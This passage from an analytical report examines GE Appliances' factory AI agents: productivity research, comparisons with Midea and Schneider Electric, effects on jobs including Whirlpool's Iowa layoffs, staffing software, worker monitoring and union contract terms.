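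Time savings are harder to turn into money. If agents save ten people half an hour at each shift meeting, and nine plants hold three meetings a day, that frees 33,750 hours a year, worth about $2 million at $60 an hour. But the company pays the same wages either way, so it benefits only if people use the half hour for something valuable, such as getting a line running sooner.

### Gains from other technology

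GE Appliances' new water-filter line in Louisville reached full output in one week, when new equipment usually takes 12 to 16 weeks, Good told Moore (2026) in *Bill Good on Automation, Digitization*. This was one of the company's most impressive results this year, but it had no stated connection with the agents. Engineers had built a digital twin, or virtual copy, of the whole line before cutting any steel. Wearing virtual-reality glasses, one engineer went "underneath" the machines and moved sensors, motors and cylinders to where maintenance workers could reach them.

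If output normally climbs steadily from zero, a start-up of 12 to 16 weeks loses six to eight weeks' production, while a one-week start-up loses half a week's. The simulation would have gained the line 5.5 to 7.5 weeks of production, more than 10% of its first year. The gain happens only once per line, and Good described only one line. He said the company is now applying 3D simulation to other processes.

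GE Appliances is also spending $3 billion over five years on its US operations. Good said that a highly automated machine often costs $3 million and that some processes need up to $10 million. By his estimate of a point's value, a $3 million machine that adds one point of output at one plant would pay for itself in a year and a half to two years.

The dishwasher plant gained more than six points in the four years to 2024, before the company announced its Gemini agents. By the same estimate, that gain is worth at least $9 million to $12 million a year.

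A rise in a plant's output in 2026 would be weak evidence of the agents' effect, because so much is changing at once. GE Appliances could learn more by comparing similar lines with and without agents, since it already tries new technology on one line first.

### Why productivity can fall first

Research on American factories gives a reason to expect losses from AI before gains. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on two large datasets. One was a 2021 survey asking plant managers which technologies they used, such as machine vision, and whether they used AI for six purposes, including quality control, equipment maintenance and logistics. The other followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

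*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% of which used some form of AI. The survey was mandatory, which makes it more representative than most.

The researchers combined the managers' answers into an index and compared it with total factor productivity, a measure of how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. After allowing for management practices, other digital tools and workers' education, plants one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly a typical difference between plants, were 1.33% less productive. When the researchers looked at changes within the same firms between 2012 and 2017, a similar difference in AI use went with a productivity loss of about 2%.

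They also tried to isolate cause and effect with an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a plant adopts AI but shouldn't otherwise affect its performance. They used whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and estimated that adopting AI reduced productivity by roughly 44%.

That number applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised. Managers who reported no lack of expertise also used only about 8% more AI than the others, so the method scales up a fairly small gap in productivity into a very large estimate.

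An overconfident manager might also report having all the necessary expertise and run the plant badly, which would make AI look harmful when it wasn't. The researchers can partly rule this out. In workshops that make small custom orders, and in firms with only one plant, the manager's answer had no significant effect on AI use or productivity. Overconfidence should have lowered productivity there too. The evidence that productivity fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it fell by anything like 44%.

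Firms that used AI in 2017 then grew faster, on average, in sales and labour productivity up to 2021. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. The comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it probably overstates the recovery somewhat.

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. About half of the loss at those plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked, particularly reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure they knew the production targets. Good says many of GE Appliances' plants date from the 1950s. An agent that gathers the figures before a shift meeting should do no harm, but if managers read its summary instead of holding the meeting, the plant could lose what its workers know about the line.

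"AI isn't plug-and-play," Kristina McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. GE Appliances has some protection against a large dip because it had been collecting factory data for years before it added agents. The study's data predate agents built on language models, so its results are a better guide to the Roper cameras than to a no-code agent that summarises a shift. Such an agent changes far less about how a factory works, so both the dip and the eventual gain may be small.

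### How many companies use AI and how many profit

A quarter of US business establishments now use AI, according to the newest Census figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In early May, the rate was 19.8% overall and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function". A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) does not account for this change when it reports a rise from 1.8% of manufacturers in September 2023 to 13.9% in February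 2026. The analysis comes from Digit Software, which sells software to manufacturers.

Other surveys give much higher rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that about half of the manufacturers in its region use AI, up from 26% in 2025, according to Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*. The surveys disagree partly because they count different things. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares a Census estimate that 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with another survey's estimate that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted it. Both can be roughly right, because big companies employ many people and are more likely to adopt AI.

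GE Appliances is therefore unusual for using AI in its factories and supply chain, though not for using AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of businesses with AI use it for sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions least likely to have it. Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

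Agents are even rarer in factories. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, citing the McKinsey survey, reports that 3% of respondents were scaling up agents in manufacturing and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. The survey also covered banks, hospitals and other organisations without factories, so the share among manufacturers is presumably higher.

Profits have not kept up with adoption. In the McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 37% attributed any improvement in operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. This would make sense if many companies save employees' time, as in the shift meetings, without turning that time into more sales or lower costs.

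The survey results are more encouraging for the areas GE Appliances has chosen. Respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. However, respondents estimated these savings themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. The top 6% were also twice as likely to have a set process for measuring AI's effects. Tinkoff and colleagues treat such practices as a way to make AI profitable, which fits McElheran's view that AI requires wider changes. But a company that already makes money from AI also has more reason to reorganise around it. Similarly, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that businesses with broader uses of AI perform better, but successful businesses can also afford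 to try more things.

Most North Carolina businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

### Midea and Schneider Electric

The closest comparison to GE Appliances is Midea, a Chinese appliance maker. In August 2025, its washing-machine factory in Jingzhou received a certificate as the world's first AI agent factory. An officer of the World Record Certification Agency said the plant had 14 agents handling 38 kinds of task, including production, quality control and maintenance, as Dou (2025) reported in *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*.

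At the same press conference, the plant's general manager, Lv Hongzhi, said that AI and robots had raised operational efficiency by more than 80%, and that a headset for inspecting materials had cut an inspection from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. The headset compares a picture of the material with the blueprint and past inspection records. The inspection time is specific, but it covers only one task. Lv did not define "operational efficiency", and the example of work that took hours and now takes minutes suggests that it refers to the speed of certain tasks rather than the number of washing machines the plant makes.

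Midea has also published savings for the whole group. *China’s Manufacturers Take AI From Office to Factory Floor for Bigger Savings* (Wang, 2026) reports that AI saved the company about CNY40 million ($5.7 million) in 2023 and CNY180 million in 2024. Midea expected to save CNY600 million in 2025 and set a target of CNY900 million ($129 million) for 2026. These annual figures are much more useful than a count of agents, although Midea has not explained how it calculates them.

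Jin Jiang, president of the subsidiary Midea Cloud, gave these figures while launching more than 40 industrial agents for sale. Midea has since developed a package of 12 modules for other plants, based on the Jingzhou factory (Midea, 2026). Like Google, Midea has an interest in showing that agents work.

Midea uses tens of thousands of agents internally. Some analyse production losses, which is much like the work behind the shift summaries at GE Appliances. If 20,000 agents produced all of Midea's planned savings for 2026, each would save about $6,450 a year, and at that rate 800 agents would save about $5.2 million. That is in line with GE Appliances' "millions of dollars", but the estimate is rough because some of Midea's savings surely come from other kinds of AI.

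Schneider Electric, a French maker of energy equipment, reports a similarly large gain at its Putuo factory in Shanghai. Output per worker rose 82% and the time to develop a new product fell 63%, according to the Shanghai government's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026). The factory adopted machine learning, AI-generated content and automation together. Its orders were also surging, and a busier factory often produces more per worker even with the same equipment.

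| Deployment | Reported result | Who gave the figure | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Appliances' supplier agent | 25% fewer back orders | The company | No starting level or dates |
| Midea's Jingzhou factory | Efficiency up by more than 80% | The plant's general manager | No definition of efficiency; robots contributed too |
| Midea as a whole | CNY180 million saved in 2024 | The president of Midea Cloud | No method; announced at a product launch |
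| Schneider Electric's Putuo factory | Output per worker up 82% | A Shanghai government website, without saying who measured it | Several technologies and surging orders |

None of these figures has a named outside auditor or a comparison group. The percentages also can't be ranked against each other, because an 80% gain in the speed of some tasks may be worth less than one extra percentage point of output. Jin did warn prospective customers that AI gives poor results in companies with incomplete data or weak digital systems. GE Appliances should have less trouble with this than most companies because it already has Brilliant Factory in place.

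## Jobs and working conditions in the plants

An 82% rise in output per worker, like the one at Schneider Electric's Shanghai factory, could mean 82% more products from the same staff, or the same number of products from 45% fewer people. GE Appliances argues that its efficiency gains bring more production, and therefore more jobs, to the United States. Its US workforce has grown since 2016, but most of that growth came before the company announced its agents.

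### Why the company expects more jobs

Bill Good says AI and automation make a plant more efficient, which offsets the lower wages that competitors pay abroad. Production therefore stays in the United States or returns to it, he argues, and the company hires people to do the work.

Good told Moore in March 2026 that automation "neutralizes many global labor advantages". He acknowledged that making an appliance now takes "a fraction of the workers it once did". But GE Appliances had created more than 4,000 jobs since 2016, because it grew while becoming more efficient. Good told NPR that AI would not replace large numbers of people, "at least in the foreseeable future".

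Good also thinks the remaining jobs are better. The company automates dull, difficult and dirty work first, so someone who used to lift parts may now be a technician who adjusts the machine that lifts them. Maintenance workers and toolmakers are scarce, and operators need more technical skill than they used to. Good told Moore that the aim is to use AI to enhance what people can do. Good also said, without giving a source, that manufacturing pays 30–40% more than many other blue-collar jobs.

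### Can efficiency make up for higher wages?

Suppose an appliance takes four hours of labour, which costs $40 an hour in the United States and $8 an hour abroad. Labour then costs $160 at the American plant and $32 at the foreign one. If freight and tariffs add $70 to the import, bringing it to $102, the American appliance is $58 more expensive. If both plants install machines that halve the labour, these costs fall to $80 for the American appliance and $86 for the import, making the American one $6 cheaper.

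Automation can therefore help a high-wage country even when its competitors buy the same machines, because wages matter less when each appliance takes less labour. But even if Good's second step is right, it may not lead to more jobs, because the American plant now needs half as many hours per appliance. It would have to double its output to keep everyone at work, and if output grew by 50%, total hours would still fall by a quarter.

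The agents probably contribute little to this kind of saving. They summarise data and write to suppliers, while robots and other machines do the assembly. They could still lower costs by reducing downtime, but foreign competitors can do that too, as Midea's agent factory suggests.

### What brought the production back

GE Appliances has announced several large projects, and the reasons it gave for them matter more here than the size of the investments.

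| Project | Announced | Jobs | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million expansion of the Roper plant in Georgia | December 2021, at $118 million | More than 600 created | Being closer to customers |
| $490 million washer project in Louisville | June 2025 | 800 promised | Being closer to customers; tariffs sped up the decision |
| $3 billion US programme over five years | August 2025 | More than 1,000 promised | Being closer to customers |
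| $1 billion plan for Appliance Park in Louisville | September 2026 | Will "help secure" 4,700 production jobs | A larger laundry business in one place; new efficiency standards in 2028 |

The projects overlap, so adding up their jobs would probably count some twice. The $490 million is part of the $1 billion, which Manufacturing Dive describes as part of the $3 billion programme that Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported.

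NPR mentioned the 600 Georgia jobs in its September report on AI, but they are unrelated to the agents. Georgia's governor announced them on 21 December 2021, more than four years before the April release (Office of Governor Brian P. Kemp, *Roper Corporation Invests $118 Million in Walker County Expansion, Creates 600 Jobs*, 2021). Robots are a more plausible reason for some of the jobs. The plant began its robotics work in 2023 and had more than tripled its use of robots when it finished the expansion in June 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive.

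The washer project also came before the April release. In CBS News' *Why GE Appliances says it's ready to bring 800 jobs back*, Lee Lagomarcino, the vice president in charge of laundry products, said moving production from China was a good long-term strategy "with tariffs or without tariffs". But the company said tariffs added costs that made it act sooner. At the time, the United States charged a 30% tariff on Chinese goods, ABC News reported.

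The $1 billion plan is the only project in the table that followed the April release. GE Appliances announced it jointly with IUE-CWA, the union that represents production workers at Appliance Park. The announcement does not mention AI. Julie Wood, a company spokeswoman, told Manufacturing Dive that the plan reflects the company's long-term strategy rather than any administration's trade policies. This is compatible with what Lagomarcino said a year earlier, since tariffs can change the timing of a move the company already wanted to make.

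The agents therefore deserve almost no credit for the first three projects. They may have made managers a little more confident about the fourth, a $400 million dryer factory, but nobody at the company has said so, and planning it presumably took longer than the four months after April.

These investments also create few jobs for the money. The Roper expansion cost about $300,000 per new job, and the washer project will cost more than $600,000 per job. These figures are consistent with Good's remark about a fraction of the workers.

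### How many jobs there are

Appliance Park had about 6,000 workers when Haier bought the company, according to Louisville Public Media's *GE Appliances Sale To China-Based Haier Is Final* (2016). By June 2025 it had about 8,000, an increase of a third, according to ABC News. The union contract covered 4,100 workers in 2020, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2020), and more than 5,000 in January 2025.

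The figure of 4,000 new jobs is less clear. When Roper celebrated its 50th anniversary, which fell in 2023, GE Appliances had already said it had hired more than 4,000 people since 2016. Good's "more than 4,000" in March 2026 may be the same figure, in which case it doesn't show how many jobs the company has added since then. Some hires also replace people who left, so 4,000 hires would mean fewer than 4,000 new jobs. Area Development's *Roper Corporation Expands LaFayette, Georgia, Factory* gives Roper's workforce as about 2,000, and by June 2025 it was about 2,500. That suggests a net gain nearer 500 than 600, although both totals are rounded.

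For Louisville, the company and the union promise to "help secure" 4,700 production jobs once the new dryer factory is fully running. That is slightly fewer than the roughly 5,000 union members who could vote on the contract in January 2025, even though the company has since promised 800 jobs from the washer project. The plan includes no promise of job growth, but the two counts may cover different groups of workers, so the difference doesn't prove that the company expects a cut.

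Some of the American jobs replace jobs elsewhere. Lagomarcino said that the Chinese washer factory "will turn off" when the Louisville one turns on. The dryers now come from a plant in Saltillo, Mexico, that GE Appliances runs with Mabe, and the company did not say how many people there would lose their jobs, according to El Cronista's *GE Appliances amplía su salida de México*.

### Whirlpool's cuts in Iowa

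Whirlpool, another American appliance maker, has by contrast been cutting jobs at its refrigerator plant in Amana, Iowa. It announced 250 layoffs for July 2025, 341 for March 2026 and 288 for July 2026, a total of 879, according to International Business Times UK's *Whirlpool Layoffs 2026* (2026). The plant once had 3,000 union workers. It had about 1,300 in February 2026, and the two later rounds of cuts would leave roughly 670.

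The machinists' union said the work had not disappeared and that Whirlpool "has chosen to do it in Mexico instead" (IAM Union, 2026). It pointed to the expansion of a refrigerator plant in Ramos Arizpe and said that Whirlpool now makes all of its French door refrigerators in Mexico. A Whirlpool executive has said that the company's Mexican workforce is growing from about 11,500 toward 13,000, Manufacturing Dive reported.

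Marc Bitzer, Whirlpool's chief executive, denies that the layoffs come from moving production to Mexico. In a letter described in *Whirlpool CEO Responds to Letter from Miller-Meeks, Hinson on Amana Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, 2026), he called the changes part of a "modernization effort" to keep the plant viable. Whirlpool says Amana will keep making French door refrigerators, which contradicts the union. In May, Bitzer said North American demand for major appliances was at its weakest since the 2008 financial crisis.

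The expansion in Mexico makes the union's explanation plausible, but weak demand could also explain some of the cuts. Neither side blames AI. "Modernization" might include automation, but Whirlpool has described a plant that does more warehousing, parts production and sub-assembly, and has not said that machines are replacing the people it laid off.

Investment in a plant doesn't guarantee its jobs. Whirlpool cut hundreds of jobs at its plant in Amana, Iowa, after putting more than $150 million into it in recent years. Tariffs didn't protect the jobs either, and cost Whirlpool $300 million in 2025, mostly on imported components. The United States has lost 83,000 factory jobs since January 2025, according to RTTNews' *Whirlpool Cuts Hundreds of Iowa Jobs as It Expands Manufacturing in Mexico*, so GE Appliances' growth is unusual.

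### Jobs lost, jobs not created and jobs changed

Layoff counts can understate how many jobs a plant loses. Whirlpool first told Iowa that it would cut 651 workers in 2025, then lowered the number of layoffs to 250 because some workers had quit or retired in the meantime. If Whirlpool didn't fill their positions, about 400 jobs disappeared without a layoff.

A growing company can also create fewer jobs than it would have needed at its old productivity. Suppose a plant with 1,000 workers raises output by 20% and output per worker by 15%. It then needs about 1,043 workers, so it can truthfully announce 43 new jobs. At the old productivity it would have needed 1,200 workers, or 157 more. Good would reply that the less efficient plant would have lost the extra orders to Mexico or China, and might have closed. Whether the 157 jobs were possible depends on whether customers would have paid that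 plant's higher price.

The most likely effect of the agents so far is that workers stay in the same positions but do different tasks, a change that headcounts don't show. GE Appliances has not attributed any layoffs to AI, and neither have its unions in their public accounts of recent contracts.

Research on factories that use AI fits this picture but does not settle the question. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's 2026 survey found businesses adopting AI without widespread layoffs. However, a survey of layoffs can easily miss jobs that companies never created, and the bank's region does not include Kentucky or Georgia. McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers using AI in 2017 later had faster growth in sales and labour productivity. Employment grows only if sales rise faster than sales per worker, so this finding is consistent with either more jobs or fewer.

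### The tasks that change

Agents might save 33,750 hours a year of gathering data before shift meetings, which is about the work of 17 full-time employees. But the company can't cut 17 jobs as a result, because the savings are spread in small amounts across hundreds of people, and gathering this data was probably nobody's whole job. Analysts who spend most of the week preparing reports are more at risk of losing their jobs.

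Writing to suppliers is easier to cut because it takes up more of each person's day. Questioning every supplier by hand takes 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. GE Appliances says its supplier agent lets the team focus on "high-value strategic growth", but doesn't say whether the team is now smaller. If the volume of parts rises and the team stays the same size, the agent may have prevented some hiring.

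Supervisors keep their jobs but lose some control over information. A plant manager who starts the day with an AI report, or a vice president who can see every workstation from Louisville, may learn about a bad hour of production before the supervisor has explained it. That should bring help sooner, but it could also lead supervisors to spend more time defending figures, particularly if the report is wrong about the cause.

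Maintenance workers are in the strongest position because their skills are scarce. Step-by-step guidance makes a less experienced mechanic more useful, and it could open the work to people who didn't grow up fixing cars or farm equipment. Over time, it might also reduce what the company is willing to pay for experience. GE Appliances still trains people for this work through apprenticeships. At Roper, a state grant helped pay for a programme to train 45 employees, fewer than 2% of the plant's staff, in robotics.

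### Staffing by software

GE Appliances has not explained how it uses AI to optimise staffing, but such software usually starts by multiplying the units a line makes per hour by the minutes of work in each unit, then dividing by 60 to get the number of people needed. A line that makes 100 dishwashers an hour with 30 minutes of work in each needs 50 people. If planners reduce the rate to 80 an hour, it needs 40.

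The software then has to assign workers to stations. It can predict absences from past attendance and match people to the stations they know how to run, and neither task requires a language model.

NPR reported that when one part of a plant needs fewer people, the company "currently" moves them to other tasks, but this does not guarantee that it will continue to do so. A manager could also use the same calculation of how many people are needed to send ten people home or leave ten vacancies unfilled.

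The calculation also omits factors such as workers' skills and their need for breaks. Fifty people are not enough if only three of them can run the leak test and two of those are absent. A schedule with no spare workers leaves nobody to cover breaks. Software that always put the fastest person at each station would also end the dishwasher plant's two-hourly rotation. GE Appliances has not said whether a team leader can overrule the software, or whether the software uses records of individual performance.

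### What the company records about workers

GE Appliances has not defined the "workforce activity" that Brilliant Factory tracks. It could be only the number of people on each line, or much more about each person. By 2018 a plant manager could see on a phone which workers were absent. The platform also collects calls for help and readings from electric screwdrivers. Anyone who combined the screwdriver readings with the staffing record could trace a loose screw to a named worker.

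Agents make it much easier to compare workers' fault counts. A supervisor who once needed a data specialist could simply ask which worker had the most faults last week. The answer might be correct but still unfair, because fault counts vary by chance. Suppose 50 workers each handle 200 dishwashers in a two-hour turn, and every station has a fault rate of 1% regardless of who works there. Each worker will average two faults, but about 5% will have five or more. That is two or three people per turn with at least two and a half times the average, and about ten people over four turns.

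Comparing people at the same station over several weeks would remove much of this noise. GE Appliances has not published who can see records about individuals, how long it keeps them or whether managers may use them for discipline. The camera alarms at Roper are public too, since everyone nearby can hear the loud music and know that someone on that part of the line has probably made a mistake.

### What the union contracts cover

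Production workers at Appliance Park belong to IUE-CWA Local 83761. They voted down two contract proposals in 2020 before accepting a third. In December 2024, 73% voted against another offer. On 29 January 2025, 72.5% approved a revised four-year contract, according to Assembly Magazine's *GE Appliances, Union Agree on New Contract* (2025). The local's president, Dino Driskell, valued the contract at about $142 million, which comes to roughly $7,100 per worker per year.

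According to CWA, the local's parent union, the contract cuts health insurance deductibles by about 60% and raises the number of workers in the top pay tier from 300 to about 1,800, based on seniority. Both sides wanted to reduce high turnover, which CWA attributes to low pay and unclear career progression.

CWA's summary doesn't mention AI, monitoring or job security. The full contract may, and the vote came 15 months before the company announced its 800 agents, so the omission is weak evidence that workers were unconcerned. The closest thing to a job guarantee is in the joint announcement of September 2026. Refrigerator production in Louisville will end in early 2027 and dryer production will begin late that year. The company promises to keep employees on the payroll in between and not to lay anyone off because of the building's refit. The promise doesn't cover layoffs for other reasons,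 such as weak demand or new software.

The company's repair technicians have bargained more directly over how it measures their work. In June 2026, a group of unions representing about 330 of them approved a three-year agreement that ties some of their raises to performance metrics. UE's *GE Factory Service Technicians Eliminate Two-Tier in Difficult Negotiations* (2026) reports that technicians at the top of the pay scale will get an extra $1 an hour in each of the second and third years if they meet the metrics, and 75 cents if they don't. Each smaller raise means about $520 less a year for a full-time technician.

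UE does not mention AI or explain what the metrics measure. But Salesforce's agents brief technicians before a visit, so a wrong diagnosis could make a technician look slow or lead to a second trip. The unions won some protection against bad measurements. The company must show technicians their figures every month, technicians can file a grievance if they think the figures are wrong, and the company can't make the targets harder during the agreement. It will meet the unions in early 2027 to discuss lowering the targets. Neither CWA's summary nor the September announcement describes similar rules for the data that Brilliant Factory collects about production workers, whose contract runs until about the start of 2029.
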